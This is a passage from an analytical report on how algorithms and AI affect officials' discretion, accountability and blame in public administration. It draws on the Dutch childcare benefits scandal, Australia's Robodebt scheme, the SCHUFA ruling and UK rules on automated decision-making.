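Officials cope with heavy caseloads by developing shortcuts, often against their managers' policy. The best shortcuts let them deal with large numbers of people fairly, but at worst, Lipsky wrote, officials give in to favouritism and stereotyping. Suppose an officer has time to examine ten of her forty claims and always picks the self-employed, because a few of them once misled her. She has in effect made her own risk score, with one feature, and hasn't tested whether it works. A statistical score might be better or worse than hers, but the office could test it.

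### From caseworkers to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers had taken over such choices in large Dutch agencies. They distinguished three kinds of organisation:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores records | Assesses cases | Runs the whole process |
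| Officials' part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None, unless someone complains or objects |
| Most important staff | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |

The Dutch student grants office went through all three. Its officials once judged for themselves whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant. They sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

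In the mid-1960s the office bought computers to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, so computers took over more of the work. By the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the decision the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in detail. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. From the late 1990s students increasingly entered the data themselves, so the clerks' jobs began to disappear too.

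Some of the old discretion moved to the designers, who had to turn the law into definitions and decision trees. For example, they chose how the system would apply the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading of a rule affects every student in the country rather than just one caseworker's clients.

But some of the discretion ended instead of passing to the system's designers. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. After the reform, a camera recorded the speed and a computer issued a fixed fine. The new law did not give anyone the prosecutor's power to take a missing sign into account.

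Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They expected the change where the law has an "if this, then that" structure and where one central organisation handles the work.

### Who decides that a system is good enough?

For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built data and algorithmic systems for the Netherlands Police. The force used no system that made decisions without human control, and its officers kept a good deal of discretion on the street. But the data professionals also made important choices when they selected a model's features and set the scores at which a person counted as low, medium or high risk.

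The data professionals also decided when a system was good enough to try out or introduce. They usually had no benchmark, such as a minimum accuracy. One had built a dashboard that had to turn green before launch. When asked how the team had decided what counted as green, this person replied that data scientists "just kinda make up" such things. Managers often could not say what they wanted in technical terms, so the data professionals proposed something and the managers agreed. Legal and privacy experts were available, but nobody remembered asking them to check an interpretation of the rules before building it into a system.

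Most of the interviewees treated user satisfaction as the main sign of success. This is worrying because Dutch officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, so users could be satisfied with a system that repeats their mistakes.

The interviewees knew about privacy and discrimination and wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal. But 85% saw their responsibility as limited because others shared it, and some expected a colleague or the officer using the system to catch errors. One said that "no one gets shot" because of an item's place on a list, then conceded that the software determines what investigators see. Fest and colleagues studied one force, which builds many of its own systems and has publicly committed to ethical standards. Forces that buy software may know even less about how its thresholds were chosen.

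Street-level officers' choices also affect the models. *Cop Code and Conduct*, a dissertation based on four ethnographic studies of the same force, found that these officers shape the police reports that data professionals use. An officer who writes "aggressive" where a colleague would write "upset" may therefore influence a model's output about people she never meets.

A generative AI system may give an interpretation of the rules that no designer chose. Staff in the state of Georgia wrote and approved 30 pairs of questions and answers for a simple chatbot. New York City piloted a chatbot that composed its own replies. That chatbot told journalists that an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, which is illegal, although no caseworker or programmer had decided to misstate the law. The Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, describes both chatbots in a 2025 report on AI and public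 workers.

### Dividing tasks by complexity and uncertainty

In 2019, Justin Bullock, a public administration scholar, proposed deciding which tasks to leave to human discretion based on their complexity (roughly how many circumstances matter) and uncertainty (roughly how hard it is to know the facts or foresee the result). Tasks low on both suit automation, and tasks high on both should stay with people, according to a summary in Université Laval's *L'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique*.

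Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, added a middle category, in which AI supports an official when a task is less structured, data are scarce or outcomes are hard to define. Their examples of a parking ticket and a domestic dispute fit the categories on either side well. A loan to a small business probably belongs in the middle, because a program can estimate the chance of repayment but an official may know something about the business that isn't in the application.

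| Task | What makes it easy or hard | Suggested division |
|---|---|---|
| Parking ticket | Few facts and a fixed penalty | Automate |
| Small-business loan | Useful data but an uncertain outcome | Program advises, official decides |
| Domestic dispute | Changing facts and many possible responses | Official decides |
| Student grant | Simple for most applicants, hard for a few | None fits well |

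Laval's summary lists student loans among the tasks where automation has narrowed officials' discretion. The calculation is simple for most students, but Dutch officials also had to decide whether parents were refusing to pay. If they were, the office might not subtract their share from the grant. That decision can depend on an undocumented family quarrel. The office therefore cannot assign the whole task to one class, and it may not know that an application is hard until someone looks at it.

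Young and colleagues also suggest automation where the quality of decisions varies greatly between officials. This can conflict with their recommendation to automate simple and certain decisions. Bail decisions, for example, vary greatly in quality between officials but are neither simple nor certain. Young and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what level of discretion people become more effective than machines.

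Bullock, Young and Wang (2020) later compared health insurance auditing with policing and found that AI's effect on discretion does not rise or fall steadily as an organisation moves from street level to system level. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion* (Putri and Syahrina, 2026) reviewed 21 empirical studies and found that officials lost more discretion in employment services, where work is highly standardised, and kept the most in policing. This fits the theory, but only four of the studies covered employment services and only one covered policing. Officials' discretion also seems to depend on more than the kind of task, since Polish employment staff almost never changed a profile, while Swiss caseworkers largely ignored their program.

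### Arbitrary officials and rigid systems

The examples of the sewing and the car are good arguments against discretion, because they show that a student's grant could depend on which official handled it and what that official thought of girls or motorists. Young and colleagues add that decisions vary with fatigue and emotional shocks, and that officials can trade favours for influence. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, also notes that low-level officials decide inconsistently and depart from policy, but he warns that opaque AI threatens the values of administrative law.

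Bovens and Zouridis cite a 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that decisions became legally much sounder when rule-based programs fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the program covered only part of the problem, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that a screen-level office may be worse than either alternative. If they are right, having a person work with a program is not a safe compromise, but their suggestion rests on one study of an older kind of system.

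A rigid system can be arbitrary too, because it treats people alike when their circumstances differ in ways that matter. Suppose a program calculates 100,000 student grants and gets 99% of them right. The 1,000 students whose grants are wrong might be all those whose parents refuse to pay. An official who knew her students and was willing to listen could have noticed the problem.

Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a rule when it produces a plainly unjust result, and a guarantee that staff will assess an individual's situation on request. These restore some discretion, but the student has to realise that her case is exceptional and ask. AI could help identify such cases because, as Young and colleagues point out, it can turn free text into data. A system might pick out a letter about a family quarrel for which the form had no box, but someone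 would still have to decide whether the quarrel justified an exception.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) distinguishes two arguments for leaving officials discretion. Lipsky held that nobody can write instructions for every case, an argument that more capable systems could weaken. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka argues instead that public services benefit from employing people with different moral outlooks, who correct one another and sometimes question an instruction or blow the whistle. Zacka's argument would still hold if systems improved, and the loss of moral diversity would be worse if those systems spread one outlook through every office.

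Zacka's argument is stronger for the organisation than for the claimant. A claimant usually meets one officer, and which officer she gets is a matter of luck. Variety among officers protects her only if they discuss difficult cases or review each other's decisions.

### Knowledge or status?

Officials may resist a system because they have relevant information that it doesn't include. Such information helped Allegheny County's call workers when the displayed score was wrong. If an office takes away these workers' discretion, it loses the use of what they know.

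Officials may also be protecting their position or habits. Lipsky observed that they try to keep and extend their autonomy, and often regard managers' attempts to limit it as illegitimate. He saw this as a conflict of interests built into the job. An experienced officer may dislike a tool that lets a recruit decide as well as she does, even if claimants would benefit.

The same conduct fits both explanations, and one person can have both motives. Counting overrides does not help tell them apart, since skilled and less skilled bail judges overrode their algorithm about equally often. An office could learn more by asking officials to record the fact behind each override, then checking whether that fact predicted how cases turned out. If it did, the office could add it to the model or make sure officials remained free to use it. If the overrides did no better than chance, the claim to special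 knowledge would look weak. Even then, the officer might be acting on a belief that claimants deserve to have a person consider their cases, rather than defending her status.

### When to spend an exception

An official who recognises a good exception may still be unable to afford it. Pokharel and colleagues, who treat exceptions as limited, worked out a general rule for when to use one. In their model, the standard rule gives each place to the neediest household, and an exception gives it to one that would benefit more. Let V(*n*, *k*) be the greatest total benefit a caseworker can expect with *n* decisions and *k* exceptions left. She should make an exception now if its gain is at least

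V(*n* − 1, *k*) − V(*n* − 1, *k* − 1)

which is what she loses later by having one exception fewer.

They proved that, under their assumptions, the size of the stakes does not affect how often she should make exceptions. If every gain doubles, the value of saving an exception also doubles, so she makes the same choices. How unevenly the gains are spread does matter. For the caseworker with two decisions and one exception left, saving the exception was worth 5 units. If every helpful exception gains 10, she should use it on the first decision whenever it would help, which is half the time. If nine in ten gain only 2 and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but she should use it on the first decision only 5% of the time. An office that rarely departs from a rule may therefore be saving its exceptions for emergencies.

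The proof assumes that the caseworker can see exactly how much each exception would gain, but real caseworkers cannot. The St. Louis records, from 2008 to 2014, do not show these gains either, but they do show how strongly exceptions varied with the number of available places. When departures from transitional housing rose by a typical amount, the odds that caseworkers would send a household to a shelter against the standard rule were 19% lower. However, the standard rule was reconstructed as a short decision tree, so some apparent exceptions may have been normal practice that the tree was too simple to capture. The results changed little with shorter or longer trees.

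### What happens to the work

Automation changed the jobs of the officials who stayed. At the Dutch grants office, staff who had once assessed students now did something like assembly-line work, and they were dissatisfied. At the agency that collects traffic fines, employees checked addresses and payments and needed no legal expertise.

The Roosevelt Institute recounts a worse case from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. Indiana replaced face-to-face interviews for health coverage and food assistance with online forms and a call centre. The new call-centre staff lacked the experience to judge complex cases, and millions of pages of documents overwhelmed them. Refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. The state had replaced experienced caseworkers with novices as well as automating part of the process, so the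 software was not solely to blame. The institute drew on news reports, published research and private discussions, which can show how such changes go wrong but not how often.

Data-Smart City Solutions' *Expanding Government’s Discretion and Accountability* is more hopeful, arguing that AI can take over data entry and scheduling and free public employees to solve harder problems. This could happen if managers let staff keep the time they save. But an officer who no longer gets easy cases has a more tiring day, and a recruit has fewer chances to learn on cases where a mistake is easy to spot. Young and colleagues list distance from tasks that help people learn as a possible harm.

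Officials now also choose whether to use AI in their own work, a choice that hardly existed when Lipsky wrote. In an October 2023 survey cited by the Roosevelt Institute, mayors reported that 2% of cities were using AI. Less than a year later, more than half of the senior American government workers in another survey said they used it regularly. The surveys measured different things, and use had probably grown in between, but the institute suspects that many employees were using AI without a formal decision by their employer. Two officers in the same office may therefore decide similar claims differently, one from the full file and the other from an AI summary, without the claimants or their manager knowing.

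## Accountability and blame

Suppose an officer refuses a disability claim because the AI summary she read left out a doctor's letter. The officer never saw the letter, her manager did not know she was using the AI program, and the company that sells it has no dealings with the claimant. Each of them can blame someone else when the claimant asks who is responsible.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, parliamentary committee or auditor, that can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Blame does not require this relationship, since a newspaper reader can blame an official who has never had a chance to explain herself. Officials may also have to explain decisions for which nobody blames them.

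### Who owes an answer to whom

In an office that buys a risk score from a company, at least four parties have something to answer for.

| Who answers | To whom | For what | Possible consequence | How the score gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | Claimant and tribunal | The decision in this case | The tribunal reverses it | She cannot explain the score |
| Manager | Senior officials and auditors | Training, workload and use of the score | Discipline | He never saw the case |
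| Supplier | Ministry | Whether the program meets the contract | Loss of the contract | It owes the claimant no answer |
| Minister | Parliament | The scheme as a whole | Resignation | She may not know who chose the threshold |

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) divides accountability into three stages: a forum obtains information, hears an explanation and can impose consequences. A supplier can block the first stage by treating its program as a trade secret. American freedom of information law lets the federal government withhold details of outside companies' software for this reason. The company behind COMPAS, the tool Eau Claire County uses to predict reoffending, kept its code secret, so journalists at ProPublica could investigate racial bias in the tool only by comparing its scores with what defendants later did.

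At the second stage, someone has to explain how the program reached the score and what the officer did with it. Developers can build a second program that explains a complex model in simplified form, but that explanation may rely on different factors from the model. Busuioc therefore wants public bodies to prefer models simple enough to read. She cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses many more. Even with a readable model, an officer may be unable to explain her decision fully, because she may not know how much the score influenced it.

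Defenders of algorithms reply that human motives are hard to inspect too. A tribunal can question an officer, but she may sincerely give reasons that she thought of after the decision. An auditor can run a program again with one fact changed and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with an officer's memory of a case. This is a real advantage, provided the auditor has access to the program.

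The third stage depends on the other two. Claimants who cannot tell why they lost are less likely to complain, and even a determined challenge can fail. Busuioc describes a Wisconsin case in which a judge cited a COMPAS score when sentencing a man to six years in prison. The state's supreme court upheld the use of the score, although the company behind COMPAS had not told the judge or the defendant how the scores were calculated.

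Busuioc concludes that managers are responsible for buying tools their staff can explain, and that individual officials remain responsible for their decisions. The first duty is easier to accept than the second because a manager can refuse to buy a tool, while an official who receives an unexplained score may only be able to ignore it, and her manager may not allow that.

### Refusing the score or sheltering behind it

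An official who must answer for errors might refuse to rely on a program she cannot defend. She might also follow it because it gives her a defence. Albright explained the effect of recommendations on Kentucky judges this way. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Surden's version of this argument, which is that if a defendant commits a crime after release, critics can point to the high score the judge ignored.

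Suppose a program recommends jail and the judge thinks it has a probability *r* of being right. Let *a* be the blame she expects for following a wrong recommendation and *b* the blame for wrongly overriding a right one. Her expected blame is (1 − *r*)*a* if she follows and *rb* if she overrides, so a judge who cared only about blame would override when

*r* < *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If an official trying to minimize blame would be blamed equally for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a right one, she overrides whenever she thinks the program is more likely wrong than right. If following the program halves the blame for an error and overriding it increases the blame by half, she overrides only when she thinks the program has less than a 25% chance of being right. She would then follow a recommendation that she thought was 70% likely to be wrong.

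The type of error also matters. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, so *a* may be close to zero when the program recommends jail. The judge would then have almost no selfish reason to override the recommendation. This fits the behavior of the bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before a contested election. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city often released defendants against the algorithm's advice, so fear of blame cannot have been their only motive.

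*Of rules and trust* (Galdames, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden University, is a small interview study of staff at different levels of Chile's Institute of Social Services, which uses algorithms to automate eligibility decisions for pensions and other benefits. Galdames found that officials who felt more personally accountable favoured using the algorithms, though he had expected accountability to make officials wary of them.

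Trust seemed to explain officials' favourable attitudes to automation. Galdames suggests that strict evaluation and audits reassured officials because they could rely on the institution to check the algorithm on their behalf. He also found some blame avoidance where officials had less discretion or were unsure who had authority over the system. The interviews show that officials can want both to be accountable for their work and to automate it, but they cannot establish that accountability caused the favourable attitudes. Officials might also feel differently about a fraud score than about a grant with fixed conditions.

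### Whom the public blames

Following an algorithm protects an official from blame only if other people accept it as an excuse. Ozer and colleagues tested this with about 2,800 people in the United States. Participants read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had either decided alone or had followed or rejected advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

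Participants blamed judges who received advice slightly more than judges who decided alone. The increase was about 9% of the scale for judges who followed the algorithm and about 6% for those who overrode it. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between advice from a person and advice from an algorithm. Participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

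In a second experiment with 1,423 people, the algorithm had no significant effect on blame. Some participants thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgment, and they blamed her more. Participants who trusted experts were harsher on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice.

These results are evidence against the idea that a score reliably protects officials from public blame. They are weaker evidence about how officials behave, because a judge who expects protection may follow the score even if she would not get it. Officials may also worry more about a supervisor or a disciplinary panel than about public opinion. Because the scenario always ended in a death after release, the results do not show who is blamed when a judge jails someone unnecessarily.

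Studies of blame for whole organisations disagree:

- *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims deservingness* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens, who blamed government less for administrative errors made by AI or with its help than for purely human ones.
- Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies no less responsible for algorithmic discrimination than for human discrimination.
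- *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* reports eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated and less likely to hold the organisation responsible, mainly because they did not think an algorithm had a prejudiced motive.

The Dutch respondents may have remembered the childcare benefits scandal, though differences in the questions or the countries could also explain the results. Respondents in the Dutch experiment also held the public body less responsible when an outside developer, rather than the body itself, had built the algorithm. A ministry might therefore escape some blame by outsourcing a system, even though citizens have less power over the supplier than over the ministry.

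### Moral buffers and moral crumple zones

How responsible an official feels may differ from how responsible others think she is. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) uses the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance that a computer can put between people and the effects of their actions. Her main examples are weapons that an operator fires from hundreds of miles away. In a benefits office, an officer who clicks "approve" beside a recommendation to stop a payment may feel that the computer made the decision, and she does not see how it affects the claimant.

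Cummings also describes an experiment suggesting that accountability can counteract this. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked some participants to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights. Those participants made fewer errors of both omission and commission, and performed better overall. An office that asks for reasons only when staff override a program might not get this benefit, because staff could avoid explaining themselves by always agreeing with the program.

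The buffer may depend on how much choice the official has left. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system offered each participant six, four, two or one of the possible actions, though anyone could reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants offered one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

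Participants with one action also chose correctly more often, because the system always left the right action available until the last round. This is a problem for an office that wants both accurate decisions and a person who feels responsible for them. Giving officers a second action would not solve it if that action were useless, and Faas and colleagues warn designers against such false choices.

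Working with AI can increase the responsibility people assign to humans for mistakes. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies about bank lending teams that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants assigned the human team member 7 to 14 points more responsibility, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, even when they imagined themselves as that team member. They thought the AI had less freedom to act, so they saw the human as the one who could have chosen otherwise.

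These participants imagined a mistake rather than working with a system, so the studies are better evidence of how people assign responsibility afterwards than of how an officer feels after working through dozens of files. Still, the results raise the possibility that an official will be blamed for something she could hardly have prevented.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and those who designed or ran it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

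One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

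Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public account concentrated on them and neglected the people who designed the control room and set the maintenance budget. A caseworker who must approve a score she cannot explain, in the two minutes her manager allows, is in a similar position to the operators. The judge in Ozer and colleagues' experiments had more responsibility for her decision because she was free to decide either way and had a duty to use her own judgment.

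### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a contribution towards childcare costs, used a risk model to select applications for checking. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the model used nationality as a predictor. High-scoring applications went to an official, so the model served as decision support. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received no information about why the model had given a high score.

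Officials could examine the parents' documents, but they treated small faults harshly. Until 2019, the tax authority and the country's highest administrative court interpreted the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit. Many families also came under suspicion without being scored, because the authority investigated everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

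Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many of them with foreign roots. In remarks on a later inquiry, the Tweede Kamer (2024), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, said that people became "fraudsters" overnight. Nobody acted on the warnings, and parents who fought back had almost no chance.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election, and the same prime minister led the next government. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry tried to explain how fraud control had become what its chair, van Nispen (2024), called a ruthless hunt. Its report to the Tweede Kamer concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and the law. Parliament had passed the harsh rules, the tax authority had applied them and the courts had upheld them. Parliament and the courts, which should have held officials to account, had therefore helped to cause the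 harm.

### Robodebt

Australian benefit recipients report their income every fortnight, while the tax office holds employers' records of their pay for the year. The Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the two to find overpayments. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the scheme averaged annual pay, dividing it equally between fortnights and treating the result as what the person had earned in each.

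Suppose, with simplified rules, that a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. A student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other sixteen, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her $13,000 over all 26 fortnights gives $500 a fortnight. She owes nothing, but the program calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the sixteen fortnights and owes $3,200.

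Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips and disprove the debt. If they did not reply, the averaged income figure was used to calculate the debt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission into the scheme found "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Commission also called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules stayed in place until somebody changed them.

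Hundreds of thousands of people received unlawful debts under the Robodebt Scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission as saying that they "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission also examined the illusory savings that the government had projected and the effects on the staff who had to run the scheme.

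From 2017, a tribunal member ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, but it did not stop the program either. Each ruling therefore helped only the recipient in that case, and the program kept sending letters to others for years.

The government conceded a court case in late 2019. The next year it settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and the prime minister apologised, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024) recounts. The commission reported in July 2023 that the Robodebt scheme had produced inaccurate results and had not complied with the Social Security Act. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had breached the code of conduct. After the commission's report, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal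 Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* pointed out that debt letters still explained little and some payment suspensions were still automatic.

### Did a human decider protect anyone?

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that human review alone does not prevent harm. Officials reviewed the flagged applications and still made decisions that ruined families. Australia's Robodebt case suggests that removing people can make matters worse, since an officer who asked an employer for payslips would have seen that many debts did not exist.

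The comparison is limited because both schemes are famous for having failed, and cases where an official stopped a bad decision do not lead to public inquiries. The systems also did different jobs. The Dutch model flagged people as suspicious, while the Australian program calculated how much people supposedly owed.

If Australia had kept its officers but told them to average income, they would have raised the same unlawful debts more slowly. Dutch parents would still have had to repay whole years of benefit if the Netherlands had removed its officials and kept the all-or-nothing rule. The officials lacked the right information and the power to act on it. Australian officers needed fortnightly pay records and a duty to obtain them before raising a debt. Dutch officials needed to know why the model had flagged a family, and permission to reclaim only the incorrect amount.

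Better prediction would have helped little in either country. A more accurate Dutch model would have flagged fewer honest parents for checking, but those who had made a small mistake would still have faced financial ruin. Robodebt's debts would still have been false even if its annual pay figures had been perfect.

Neither scandal is a clear case of the moral crumple zone, because the official inquiries focused mostly on ministers, senior officials and institutions rather than front-line staff. For years before the inquiries, however, claimants bore the consequences of the failure. They were the people nearest to the system with the least control over it, and both governments had left them to prove that it was wrong.

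## How the law separates supporting a decision from making one

A claimant who wants to contest a decision may have more rights if a machine made it than if a machine only advised the official. European data protection law restricts automated decisions and gives people special safeguards against them. These protections mostly don't apply when an official takes a real part in the decision, so a claimant's rights depend largely on how the law distinguishes real involvement from a formality.

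### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, applies to a decision about a person if it rests solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. An example is a program refusing a benefit without an official looking at the claim.

Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle but allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when a law authorises them and protects the people affected. Public bodies mostly need such a law. The regulation's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions. A parliament could therefore let a program refuse benefits, as long as claimants can have a person intervene, give their side and challenge the result.

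The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered where advice ends and a decision begins in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

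The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only preparatory, SCHUFA would not have to explain it because SCHUFA had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In a later case, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*, the court ruled that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must put the claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

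Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score's legal status depends on how people use it. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). By the same reasoning, the profiles that Polish employment staff changed in fewer than one in a hundred cases look like decisions, while the suggestions that Swiss caseworkers ignored do not. But frequent agreement does not prove that officials relied on a score, because they might have decided the same way without it.

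The ruling may also apply less directly to a ministry that calculates its own scores. The gap that worried the court arose because one company held the explanation and another made the final decision. A ministry that does both cannot blame a supplier for withholding the explanation. The court's broad reading of "decision" could still cover the ministry's score, but one of the court's main reasons for that reading would not apply.

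### Meaningful human involvement in British law

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union and has since loosened this part of it. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, such as predicting their behaviour.

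The Act does not define "meaningful". It lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, stating that particular kinds of case do or do not involve people meaningfully. A government could use this power to rule out quick approvals or to declare them sufficient.

Organisations can now generally make significant automated decisions lawfully if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health or ethnic origin. For example, a ministry would normally need either the claimant's explicit consent or both legal authority and a substantial public interest to automate decisions on a disability benefit.

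The Act sets different rules for the intelligence services and the police. A decision by the intelligence services is entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an official had that opportunity but never used it, the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test, though it might still count as automated under the ordinary one. The police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can.

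In DWP's advances scheme, the legal analysis depends on which step a lawyer examines. An officer who investigates a flagged request without seeing its score probably takes a meaningful part in any refusal. If a low score leads to payment without an officer, the approval is arguably a solely automated decision, although few claimants would contest it. The flag could also be a decision in its own right if its effects were serious enough. A day's delay is unlikely to qualify, but suspending someone's benefit for months might. Similarly, freezing a bank account because of possible fraud can be a significant decision, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator.

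### What regulators count as a real review

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 lists five things a reviewer should do or have. For each one, the table describes a hypothetical benefits officer who does not meet it.

| What the ICO expects | An officer who falls short |
|---|---|
| Review at a point where it can affect the outcome | She opens the file after the refusal letter has gone |
| Ability to influence the outcome | The system closes the case whatever she enters |
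| Discretion and authority to change the decision | Only her manager can reverse a refusal |
| Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Nobody has told her that the score ignores medical letters |
| Attention to the data and factors behind the decision | She sees the score but not the claim |

The reviewer has to meet these expectations in every case, because any cases that spot checks miss are still automated decisions. Designing the system or entering its data does not count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record what the reviewer did.

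Many organisations seem to overestimate how involved their staff are in decisions. In *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, the ICO found that most employers described their tools as decision support, although the evidence indicated that they were making solely automated decisions. In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review every score but read the green applications first and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treated these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager had clicked the button.

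Public offices that rank people could easily have the same problem. A housing officer might study the ten households at the top of a list and reject the bottom fifty in a batch. The refusals would then be automated decisions, even though a person had decided which families got homes. An auditor who sampled only successful applications would see thorough human involvement and miss the automated refusals.

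LOTI, which helps London boroughs use technology, gives councils similar advice. *Humans in the lead* (2026), its report with the law firm Shoosmiths, states that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and is also a duty in its own right under data protection law. According to the report, the review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

The ICO's five expectations concern the reviewer's position and conduct, so a reviewer could meet them all and still miss most of the system's mistakes. In experiments, explanations did not help Dutch police officers make better choices, so training reviewers to understand the system's logic may not be enough. The guidance would still prevent some of the worst arrangements, such as assigning a reviewer who has no power to change anything.

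Another weakness is the ICO's view that a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule set by a person. The ICO gives the harmless example of a shop that decides which payment cards to accept, but Robodebt caused damage by applying a simple rule about averaging income. The ICO also states in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an automated decision need not involve a complex algorithm, so it is unclear whether a scheme like Robodebt would count as automated decision-making.

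This guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026). In mid-November the regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The finished guidance will inform a statutory code of practice.

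### When the machine only advises

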